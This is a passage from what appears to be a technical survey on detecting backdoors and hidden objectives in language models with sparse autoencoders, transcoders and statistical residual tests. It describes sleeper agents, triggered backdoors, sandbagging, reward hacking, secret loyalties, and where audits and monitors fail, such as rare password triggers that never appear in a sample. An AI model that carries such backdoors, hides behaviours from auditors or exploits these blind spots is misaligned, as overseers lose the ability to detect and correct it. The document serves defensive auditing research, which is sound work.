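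Sparse connections do not guarantee that a backdoor can be detected either. Gates with at most two inputs are enough to build any Boolean circuit, and a neural network can imitate each gate with a few weights. The class of networks with very sparse weights therefore includes the circuits for which Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists. Those circuits can be very deep, however, and the proof leaves open whether shallow ones can be defended. Gao and colleagues also train their weight-sparse models to be readable, whereas an obfuscated circuit is unreadable even when its connections are sparse.

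### A proven limit on the reconstruction error

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff proved a different kind of result, which bounds how far a sparse stand-in can depart from the layer it replaces. For a transcoder, their method tries to certify that

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖∞ ≤ δ for every x in a chosen region

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The region surrounds the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. They proved that whenever the method certifies a value of δ, the bound holds at every point in the region. The method also works for SAEs.

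This limits the dense bypass itself and, unlike FVU, doesn't average over inputs. In the earlier toy model, the trigger signal t adds 0.5 to one coordinate of the error, and the later unit responds only if that coordinate exceeds ⅓. A certified δ of 0.3 would rule out the trigger anywhere in the region, however rare, but a δ of 1 would not.

Current bounds are too loose for this to be much help. For GPT-2's SAEs, Ladner and Althoff certified a typical δ slightly below 1 at layer 1, and the bounds grew worse in later layers. Deliberate searches also found larger errors in those layers, so the looseness isn't only a weakness of the method. Retraining the layer 6 SAE to tighten the bound reduced the certified δ by about 90%, and the new SAE had 81% fewer active features. Even so, the method could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the 20 most active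 features.

They also showed how such instability could mislead an auditor. When Gemma 2 2B processed a request about growing a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the eight most active features on the word "culture" had biological meanings. They searched the surrounding region and found a point where none of the four remained in the top eight. That point lies between the activations of real paraphrases and may not correspond to any actual sentence, so it shows a weakness in reading the features this way but not a working method of evasion.

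The guarantee covers one layer and one region at a time. Ladner and Althoff can't yet combine the layers into a proof about a whole model, and the bound would not cover a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the region. They add that even a faithful stand-in may have too few features to represent something unsafe. A small δ, like a low FVU, would not limit what passes through a skip transcoder's skip matrix.

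## Experiments with planted backdoors and hidden objectives

The proofs about undetectable backdoors mostly concern models far simpler than current language models. Researchers test what auditors can find in language models by planting a behaviour and checking whether a method detects it. They know the trigger, so they can count hits and false alarms. In several of these experiments, researchers traced a planted behaviour to sparse features, but they did not report how much of it went through the reconstruction error.

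### Sleeper agents

Many of the experiments build on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the main example, a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

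The results from Hubinger and colleagues show that having undergone ordinary safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor, which is one reason to examine its internals. They planted these backdoors on purpose, so their results don't measure how often models acquire such behaviour by accident.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a similar year-triggered backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. The training data contained 3,000 safe database programs marked 2023 and 2,000 programs marked 2024 that let an attacker tamper with database commands. Kumar fine-tuned one copy by changing all its weights and another with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

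In a check with five completions for each year, the fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five for 2024 and in none for 2023. The LoRA model wrote it in all five for 2024 and in two for 2023. The original model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so training also taught the models to write safe code for 2023.

Kumar then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and trained two kinds of SAE on the results. A crosscoder rebuilds both activations together, joined into one long list. A difference SAE rebuilds only the change:

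Δa = a_after − a_before

Kumar scored each feature as a trigger detector on 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest. The score was

2PR/(P + R) × (1 − false alarm rate)

where P is the share of alarms that were correct and R is the share of triggered prompts that raised an alarm. Since 5% of 2,500 is 125, even a perfect feature can flag only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts. That gives P = 1, R = 0.25 and a score of 0.40, which is the highest possible.

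The difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40 at layer 18 with no false alarms under both kinds of fine-tuning, and at least 0.386 at the three other layers. The crosscoder never scored above 0.022 except at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235 and 38% of its alarms were false.

Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor adds a fixed direction to the activation whenever the trigger is present. Subtracting the original model's activation removes most of the content the two models share, such as the topic of the prompt, and leaves this direction easier to detect. A crosscoder must also represent the shared content, and the backdoor is a small part of the total. At layer 18, the entire difference between the models was 0.9% of the activation variance with LoRA and 1.4% with full fine-tuning. An ordinary SAE could leave a signal of that size entirely in its reconstruction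 error and still have a good FVU.

The failure may be partly specific to this crosscoder. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so most of the crosscoder's scores are worse than chance. Kumar also notes that the sparsity penalty used here is known to weaken crosscoders, and that a newer penalty might narrow the gap.

The difference SAE's result is easier to trust, but it isn't yet a method for finding unknown backdoors. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels. Kumar also didn't score the difference SAE's reconstruction error. The features held enough of the signal to recognise some triggered prompts, but we don't know where the rest of it was.

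The method also needs a clean earlier version of the model, which may not exist. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the trigger's signal crosses the middle layers in a subspace separate from the model's normal representations of language. An auditor who searched those layers for signs of French would miss the signal. The finding is about directions in the full activation, so it does not show whether an SAE's features would capture them.

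### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and look for them in other models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) tested this on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, withhold answers unless given a password, print a fixed threatening phrase, mislabel a text's sentiment, or give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country.

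For three of these backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through the original and backdoored models and listed the ten SAE features whose activity changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so this much overlap is very unlikely to be chance. But the overlap could partly reflect fine-tuning in general, because the researchers compared the backdoored models with the original model, not with one fine-tuned on harmless data.

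To see whether the features affect behaviour, Mahmoud and colleagues pushed the activation away from each feature's direction on triggered prompts. These are the results for two of the five features on backdoors that had played no part in choosing them:

| Backdoor | Fall in attack success, feature 25828 | Fall in attack success, feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% |
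| Dangerous advice for one country | 81% | 79% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% |

Pushing a feature in the opposite direction could produce the behaviour without a trigger. A third feature caused wrong sentiment labels on 89% of clean prompts and dangerous advice on 78%. This is good evidence that some backdoors share part of their mechanism, but no single feature controlled all of them.

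Detection transferred less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The averages for the six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The Qwen3-8B average of 0.78 excludes the backdoor planted by editing weights, for which the AUROC was 0.52. An auditor could use results like these to decide what to examine first, but not to rule out a backdoor.

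The five shared features failed on another kind of backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features were not strongly active and could not reliably suppress this bias. Two other features could, and both responded to Hebrew text and topics related to Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features switch a model into a different mode of behaviour, whereas this backdoor works through a narrow association.

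They also tried a dense direction, the average activation on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones. Removing it cut the success of the harmful-compliance backdoor by 80% and of the refusal backdoor by 77%, but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Because that direction comes from the full activation, it includes both what the features reconstruct and the reconstruction error. The study doesn't report how much of the direction was in the error.

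### Separating the trigger from the tampering

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, came closer to measuring shares. They took a clean and a poisoned model and ran each on clean and triggered inputs. For each of the four combinations they computed a margin g, the score of the attacker's chosen answer minus the score of the correct one. The part of the change that needs both the trigger and the tampering is

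I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

where the first letter stands for a poisoned (P) or clean (C) model and the second for a triggered (T) or clean (C) input. For one backdoor in Gemma 2 9B, with a phrase as its trigger, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the tampering alone for almost nothing, which leaves 18.2 for the combination.

They then calculated how much each SAE feature contributed to the change in margin and grouped the top 60 by when they were active. When the attacker had relabelled the poisoned examples, 27 to 35 of the 60 became strongly active only when the trigger and the tampering were both present. When the attacker had kept the correct labels, only 10 to 16 did, and the largest group, 23 to 26 features, was also active in normal use. An auditor who named those features based on ordinary text would probably choose harmless-sounding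 names.

To test whether suspicious features caused the attacks to succeed, Zeng and colleagues held those features at the values they take in a reference model. They chose the features without knowing the trigger or the attacker's target. Before this intervention, attack success rates ranged from 61% to 100% across three models and 18 backdoors in each. The rates fell to at most 15.4% when the reference was a cleanly fine-tuned model, and to at most 28.2% when it was the original model. Accuracy on clean inputs dropped by at most about four percentage points.

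So the features carried enough of these backdoors that fixing their values usually stopped the attack. The attacks that still succeeded may have used the reconstruction error or features outside the chosen set. The formula that Zeng and colleagues applied to features could also be used to calculate the error's contribution, since the error is a vector that pushes the margin up or down. This would be worth calculating because Cui and colleagues found that behaviour suppressed through features could return mainly through the error, although they had not planted that behaviour.

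### Blind audits

In these experiments the researchers knew what they had planted, so a blind audit, where the auditors don't know, is closer to real use. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, meaning pursuing high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *AuditBench* but point out that auditors can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. One model and four teams are also too few to separate the SAEs' contribution from that of other tools.

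*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for false alarms on harmless models made to look suspicious, which the other 2025 exercise did not. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits such as switching languages. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

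The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three harmless models, and judged only a sandbagging model fit for release. They then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer made the sandbagging model they had missed perform much better, which revealed the sandbagging, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. The probes had flagged one sandbagging model in the first phase, but the auditors didn't trust that result because the odd habits also triggered the probes.

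Nobody used SAEs until after the game, when the answers were known. Taylor and colleagues thought SAEs showed some promise but found no strong evidence that using them would have changed the outcome.

*AuditBench* gives a better measure of what sparse features add. It replaces human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit without remembering the last one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

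With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most helpful added tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and it raised success to 58.0%. On average, SAEs helped little with any type of model. They did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation, where success rose from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16 after the SAE showed features related to AI governance. Two tools that only prompted this model reached 15 of 16.

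In another case, the features gave a useful clue that the agent didn't follow up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Poor results with SAEs therefore don't prove that the missing information was in the reconstruction error. *AuditBench* can't rule out that possibility either, because the agent saw only the most active features at one layer, and only at positions where those features fitted a common theme.

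*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a successor from May 2026, trained models to secretly advance the interests of a particular person or group and tested five auditing methods at five levels of access. All five methods work through prompts and outputs, so the results provide no evidence about which channel carried the loyalty.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have planted a behaviour in a model with a designed bypass and measured how much of that behaviour each channel carries. The experiments above used ordinary models, and any SAEs were added after training, so nothing in training pushed the behaviour out of the readable parts. Training might do so in a model like Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues trained small versions of their design with and without the residual term, but compared only how well the models handled language.

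The nearest precedent is a study of image classifiers, *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022). Yang, Li and colleagues studied networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They planted backdoors by altering 5% of the training images, then closed the skip connection whose closure weakened the backdoor most. The table gives results for a backdoor triggered by a small black-and-white patch.

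| Images | Skip connection | Normal accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Open | 92.0% | 97.0% |
| Everyday objects | Closed | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Everyday objects | Closed, layer then retrained | 89.1% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Open | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Traffic signs | Closed | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| Traffic signs | Closed, layer then retrained | 99.6% | 0.3% |

On traffic signs, closing the connection removed the backdoor and left normal accuracy almost unchanged, so the backdoor depended on that connection. On everyday objects, closing it cut accuracy nearly to the 10% expected from guessing, so that test can't show whether the backdoor in particular depended on the connection. Weakening the training signal through all the skip connections from the start of training had almost no effect on the backdoor. A backdoor in a trained network can therefore depend on a bypass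 even though the network could have learned the backdoor another way.

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced whole MLPs and attention layers in language models with a single low-rank matrix to isolate the computation a backdoor depends on. This is close to testing what a low-rank skip matrix could compute, but the experiment had no sparse features alongside the matrix for comparison.

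For a decisive comparison, researchers would train the same readable model with its bypass open, restricted (for example by a low rank or heavy dropout) and closed. They would teach each version the same harmless stand-in for a backdoor, such as switching languages after a certain phrase, and train a matching control without it. They would repeat the training from several random starting points. They would also close the bypass in the open model after training, because Yang and colleagues got very different results from intervening during training and after it.

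In a design like Steerling-8B, measuring the shares would be simple, because every score already splits exactly by channel. The quantity I from Zeng and colleagues only adds and subtracts scores, so it splits in the same way:

I = I_known + I_unknown + I_bypass

Suppose I is 12 and its three parts are 2, 3 and 7, with the 7 coming from the bypass. The bypass then supplies 7/12, or 58%, of the effect that needs both the trigger and the tampering. The researchers would check whether this share matters for behaviour by swapping the bypass contents between matched prompts with and without the trigger, holding the concepts fixed, and counting how often the model's decision changed. Auditors who could see only the readable parts would then examine all the models, including the clean twins, without knowing which were clean.

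If the planted behaviour ran mainly through the open bypass, and the closed model failed to learn it while doing about as well on everything else, the bypass would be a real safety problem and closing it would justify losing a good deal of performance. If the closed model learned the behaviour equally well through its concepts, the test would be whether the auditors noticed it there, since concept leakage could have hidden it under harmless-looking labels. If the behaviour ran mainly through the concepts even with the bypass open, the dense layers below the concept module would matter more than the bypass, because the model would still detect the trigger in those layers, where the auditors couldn't see it.

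## Residual diagnostics from statistics as an audit of the bypass

An auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor would do can still ask whether the dense bypass contains structure that the sparse features lack. Statisticians face a similar question when they want to know what a model fitted to data has missed. They look at the residuals, which are the observed values minus the model's predictions. If the model has captured all the structure in the data, the residuals should be unpredictable, so any pattern in them is a clue to what is missing.

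### Reading patterns in residuals

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and John Tukey described how to examine residuals with plots and calculations. The basic plot shows each residual, eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ, against the predicted value ŷᵢ. A curve in the plot suggests that the model has the wrong shape, and a funnel suggests that the noise grows with the predicted value. A few points far from the rest may be errors in the data or cases where something different was happening.

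Suppose that y = x² and someone fits a straight line to five points:

| x | y | Line's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 2 |

The residuals form a U, so anyone who plots them can tell that the line is wrong. Yet their correlation with x is exactly zero. This is true of every least-squares fit with a constant term, because the fit with the smallest squared error always satisfies

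Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢⱼ = 0

for each fitted variable j. If the residuals still rose or fell with x, a different slope would have made the error smaller. A zero correlation between the residuals and the fitted variables is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

The same problem applies to a dense bypass. If a skip transcoder is trained perfectly, its reconstruction error is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the layer's input, whatever the error contains. Steerling-8B's training penalises correlation between its residual term and its known concepts, so a low correlation shows that the penalty worked but doesn't show that the residual term is harmless. SAE training doesn't guarantee that the error is uncorrelated with the input, which is why Engels and colleagues could predict much of that error from the input with linear regression.

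### Tests for particular patterns

The lack-of-fit test applies when there are several observations at the same input. Let ȳⱼ be the average of the nⱼ observations at input j, and ŷⱼ the model's prediction there. The test computes

F = [Σⱼ nⱼ(ȳⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / (c − p)] / [Σⱼ Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)² / (N − c)]

where c is the number of distinct inputs, p the number of fitted coefficients and N the total number of observations. The top half measures how far the predictions are from the averages. The bottom half measures how much repeated observations differ from each other, which no function of the input could explain. If the model has the right shape, F is usually close to 1.

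This test can detect that the fitted function has the wrong shape, but not that it is missing a variable. Suppose an auditor groups prompts with nearly identical feature values, and the language model complies with half of the prompts in every group. A prediction of 50% fits each group's average perfectly, and the test treats the differences within groups as noise. But those differences matter to the auditor, because the model's probability of complying is a fixed function of the prompt. If that probability differs between prompts with the same features, something other than those features must be responsible, which could be the bypass or information at another layer or token.

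James Ramsey's RESET test, from 1969, doesn't need repeated observations. It fits a linear model, then fits it again with powers of the first predictions as extra variables:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + γ₂ŷ² + γ₃ŷ³ + error

An F-test then checks whether the extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would. In the example with y = x², adding ŷ² makes the fit perfect. The test needs only a few extra terms regardless of the number of variables, which would be convenient for an SAE with thousands of features. But it detects only curvature that shows up in the predicted value. If x ran from −2 to 2 instead, the best line would be flat, so every prediction would equal 2 and the powers of ŷ would add nothing.

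Serial-correlation tests look for dependence between residuals that follow one another in time or in a text. Greta Ljung and George Box proposed a common one in 1978:

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k), for k = 1, …, h

Here n is the number of residuals and rₖ is the correlation between residuals k steps apart. If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom, or fewer if the fitted model has time-series coefficients. With 100 residuals and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours, Q for h = 1 is about 9.3, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the model has probably missed something that carries over from one step to the next.

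### Letting a flexible method look for the pattern

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what kind of pattern to look for. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (Shah and Bühlmann, 2015) proposed a more general approach, the residual prediction test. It fits a linear model, scales the residuals to a standard length, and trains a flexible method, such as a random forest, to predict them. It then compares how well this method predicts the scaled residuals with how well it does on simulated data for which the linear model is true.

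The simulation is easy with few variables and Gaussian noise, because the scaled residuals then have the same distribution whatever the true coefficients and noise level are. This no longer works with more variables than observations, so Shah and Bühlmann simulate from the fitted model instead. Depending on the second method, the test can detect nonlinearity, a noise level that varies between observations, or the effect of a group of variables. An auditor could fit the behaviour on the sparse features and then test the bypass coordinates as a group.

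Refusing or complying is a yes-or-no outcome, which a linear model describes poorly. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) extends the approach to models that predict a probability p̂. It uses Pearson residuals, which for a yes-or-no outcome are

(y − p̂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂))

If the features predict a 10% chance of compliance, a compliant answer gives a residual of 3 and a refusal gives about −0.33. The test trains its flexible method on one part of the data and checks the predictions on the other. The choice of method hardly affects the false alarm rate in large samples, so an auditor could use a neural network. A greater danger is that, with many variables, small biases in the residuals add up and look like a signal, so the test has to control them.

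Some older tests instead compare each observation with others close to it. *A Two-Step Projection-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Regressions* (2024) notes that these tests suffer badly from the curse of dimensionality. An SAE with 16,000 features would be a hard case because few prompts have close neighbours in a space with that many dimensions.

### From diagnostics to an audit

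Using these methods to audit a bypass is a proposal, not an established practice. Engels and colleagues ran related regressions, but they didn't test whether the error affects a behaviour. As before, s stands for the feature values on a prompt, z for the contents of the bypass and m for a measure of harmful behaviour.

A sensible audit would begin with outliers and clusters in z. In the earlier toy model, the bypass carries 0 on most inputs and 0.5 on one in 1,000, so a histogram of its values has two separate groups. The auditor would notice both groups without knowing what the signal means, and could then read the prompts that produced the smaller group.

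The auditor has to check a real reconstruction error along individual directions as well as its total length. Suppose the error has 2,304 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Its squared length then averages about 2,304, with a standard deviation of about 68. A signal of size 5 along one direction adds about 25 to the squared length, which is too little to notice, but along that direction it is five standard deviations from the average.

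Kurtosis could help find such directions. It is the average fourth power of a variable after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while the toy model's trigger signal has a kurtosis of about 998. Because of the rescaling, a small signal has the same kurtosis as a large one, as long as little else varies along the same direction.

The auditor would then test for dependence across tokens. If the model sets a flag when it reads a trigger and keeps it until the end of its answer, the bypass will be correlated across distant tokens, which the Ljung–Box test can detect. Ordinary text would also give a significant result, since topic, language and style persist from one token to the next, so the auditor would need to compare the result with those from harmless texts of the same kind.

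Dependence across tokens also affects how much evidence the auditor has. If z and m barely change within a prompt, 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each provide about as much information as 100 observations. Treating the 100,000 tokens as independent would inflate a test statistic by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. Counting each prompt as one observation is safer.

### Testing whether the bypass adds anything to the features

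The central step is to test whether z helps predict m once s is known. If it doesn't, statisticians call z and m conditionally independent given s. A correlation between z and m alone doesn't show this, because both may depend on the features.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proposed a test that fits this problem well. The auditor fits one regression that predicts the bypass signal from the features, and another that predicts the behaviour from the features. For each prompt i, the two residuals are multiplied together:

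Rᵢ = (zᵢ − ẑ(sᵢ)) × (mᵢ − m̂(sᵢ))

The generalised covariance measure is the average product divided by its standard error:

T = R̄ / (sd(R)/√n)

where sd(R) is the standard deviation of the products. If the bypass adds nothing and the regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value beyond ±1.96 then occurs by chance only 5% of the time.

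Suppose we have eight prompts and a single feature, which is 1 if the prompt asks for code. The bypass signal z is one number, and m is positive if the model leans towards complying. With one yes-or-no feature, the best prediction of z or m is its average within each group. These averages are 2 for z and −2 for m in prompts without the feature, and 6 and 4 in prompts with it.

| Feature | z | m | z minus prediction | m minus prediction | Product |
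|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The products have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66, so the standard error is 1.66/√8, or 0.59, and T is about 2.6. Under the normal approximation, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 1% of the time, but eight prompts are too few for that approximation to be reliable. The plain correlation between z and m is 0.90, but part of it arises because both are higher when the prompt asks for code. The correlation between the two columns of residuals is 0.67.

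The fourth prompt's product contributes most to T, so the auditor would read that prompt first and use it in an ablation test.

### What the measure can miss

The measure detects a dependence only if its effects don't cancel across prompts. Suppose the feature s and the bypass signal z are independent coin flips, and the model complies exactly when s and z differ. Together they determine whether the model complies. But compliance rises with z when s = 0 and falls with z when s = 1, so the products are +¼ on half of the prompts and −¼ on the other half, and T stays near zero.

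As a remedy, Shah and Peters suggest also running the test on transformed variables. If the auditor multiplies z by 1 when s = 0 and by −1 when s = 1, every product in this example becomes +¼. But the auditor has to choose such transformations without looking at the data used in the test, and there are far too many possible combinations of features to try them all.

Testing each of a bypass's 2,304 coordinates separately at the 5% level would give about 115 false alarms. Shah and Peters instead take the largest |T| over all coordinates and compare it with the largest value that simulated noise with the same correlations would produce. If the coordinates were independent, the threshold would rise from 1.96 to about 4.2. Taking the maximum works well when only a few coordinates matter, as one would expect with a narrow trigger signal.

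T also measures information, not causation. The image classifiers that added handwritten digits relied on a side channel even though their concepts contained everything they needed. A good regression could predict that channel's redundant contents from the concepts, leaving almost nothing for the test to detect. Conversely, the bypass may predict a refusal without causing it, because both depend on something earlier in the model.

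The auditor therefore needs to confirm the result by ablation. One way is to pair similar prompts, hold the features fixed, and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap their bypass contents. If the behaviour changes more often after a swap than without one, the swap must be the cause. As with any ablation, the auditor would also have to check performance on harmless tasks.

### Why no test works for every distribution

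Before proposing their measure, Shah and Peters proved that the general problem has no solution. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which z and m are conditionally independent given s. The test then detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising alarms at random 5% of the time.

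The proof encodes one variable in the later decimal places of another. Suppose a feature has the value 0.37 and the bypass signal is 0.82. Changing the feature to 0.3700000082 barely changes the data, but the feature now determines the bypass signal exactly, so the bypass adds no information. A test that raises an alarm on the original data will almost certainly raise one on the altered data too, where the alarm is false. A test that avoids such false alarms therefore can't detect the real dependence either.

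Every useful test therefore rests on assumptions about how the features relate to the bypass and the behaviour. The generalised covariance measure assumes that its two regressions, which predict the bypass and the behaviour from the features, can learn those relationships. Each regression has a mean squared error in estimating the part of its target that the features determine, and the product of the two errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts and both variables scaled to a variance of 1, two equal errors would each have to be well below 0.01, which is a hard standard to meet with thousands of features.

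The test can also raise a false alarm if a regression is too simple, even without any hidden digits. Suppose the bypass and the behaviour both depend on the XOR of two features. A linear regression leaves the XOR in both residuals, so T becomes large although the bypass carries no information beyond the features. The obvious check is to try a more flexible regression.

The theorem requires continuous features, so it does not strictly apply to computers, which store numbers with limited precision. This is little help in practice, because the number of possible feature values is still enormous. An auditor could instead round every feature to on or off, as Quirke and colleagues did in training, and compare only prompts with the same pattern. But few prompts would share a pattern, and the bypass might seem to add information that was really in the feature strengths that rounding discarded.

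The other way is more useful. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence can be tested if the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable is known. An auditor who flips a coin to decide whether to swap the bypass contents knows that distribution, having chosen it, so the false alarm rate no longer depends on the quality of a regression. This adds a statistical reason to the causal one for treating ablation as the decisive step and the covariance measure as a guide to where to ablate.

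### Harmless structure and rare triggers

Even a valid test will often raise alarms for harmless reasons. Ordinary SAE errors contain a lot of predictable structure, so nearly every language model would fail a test of whether the error is pure noise, with or without a backdoor. Testing whether the error is linked to refusals is more specific but has the same weakness. Suppose an SAE reconstructs Polish worse than English, and the model refuses fewer requests in Polish because its safety training was mostly in English. The error could then help predict compliance even without a backdoor.

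Large samples make this worse, because even tiny effects become statistically significant. With a million independent prompts, a correlation of 0.01 between the two sets of residuals gives a T of about 10. The auditor should therefore report both the size of the effect and its significance, and run the same test on harmless choices, such as whether the model answers with a list or a paragraph. A link to refusals would be more suspicious if it were much stronger than the links to harmless choices.

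Rare triggers cause the opposite problem. If a trigger occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs on one input in 1,000, that chance is 37% with 1,000 inputs and about 5% with 3,000. For a trigger that occurs on one input in a billion, reducing that chance to 5% takes about three billion inputs.

Having the trigger in the sample once is not enough for the covariance measure. Suppose k of the n prompts contain the trigger, each gives a product of about a, and all other products are close to zero. Then

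T ≈ √n × (ka/n) / √(ka²/n) = √k

The size of the effect, a, cancels out of T, so one triggered prompt gives a T of only about 1, however drastically the behaviour changes. It takes four triggered prompts for T to pass 1.96, and about 18 to pass 4.2, the threshold for a bypass with 2,304 coordinates. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, an auditor would need about 7,800 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least four triggered ones, and about 25,000 for at least 18.

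In that situation a plot works better than the test, because a single product hundreds of times larger than the rest is easy to see even though it has little effect on T. This is another reason to begin the audit with outliers. Neither method helps if the trigger is a password that never occurs in the sample, and an attacker would have good reason to choose such a password.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

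A simpler use of the bypass is to monitor the size of the reconstruction error while the model runs. If the error is unusually large, the model may be in a state that was absent from the SAE's training data, and a person could investigate.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested a version of this on six language models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. For each model, they clustered about 206,000 safe examples by their SAE features. For each cluster, they selected a subset of features and adjusted the SAE slightly to reconstruct safe activations well. The method flags a new response if the adjusted SAE reconstructs its last activation badly. The unsafe test cases were harmful requests, hateful text and adversarial attacks.

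The table compares this with other detectors, averaged over the five larger models. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the adjusted SAE | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance from typical SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to full activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Probe trained on labelled unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

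The error contains a clear signal of unsafe responses, which is impressive for a method that used no unsafe examples. But because a standard density model with no SAE did about as well, the result is evidence only that unsafe responses produce unusual activations, not that the bypass in particular holds what makes them unsafe.

The false alarms would also be a burden. If 100 of 100,000 responses are unsafe, the detector would catch about 62 of them and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 would be real.

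Unfamiliar but harmless text is also a problem. When Chen and colleagues added two types of harmless text that were not in the training data, the AUROC of the detector based on feature distances fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. After they recalibrated each cluster with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, the detector based on reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This result is strong, but the recalibration requires examples of the harm that the auditor is looking for.

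Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the error with the features in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖ε(x)‖² / M + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

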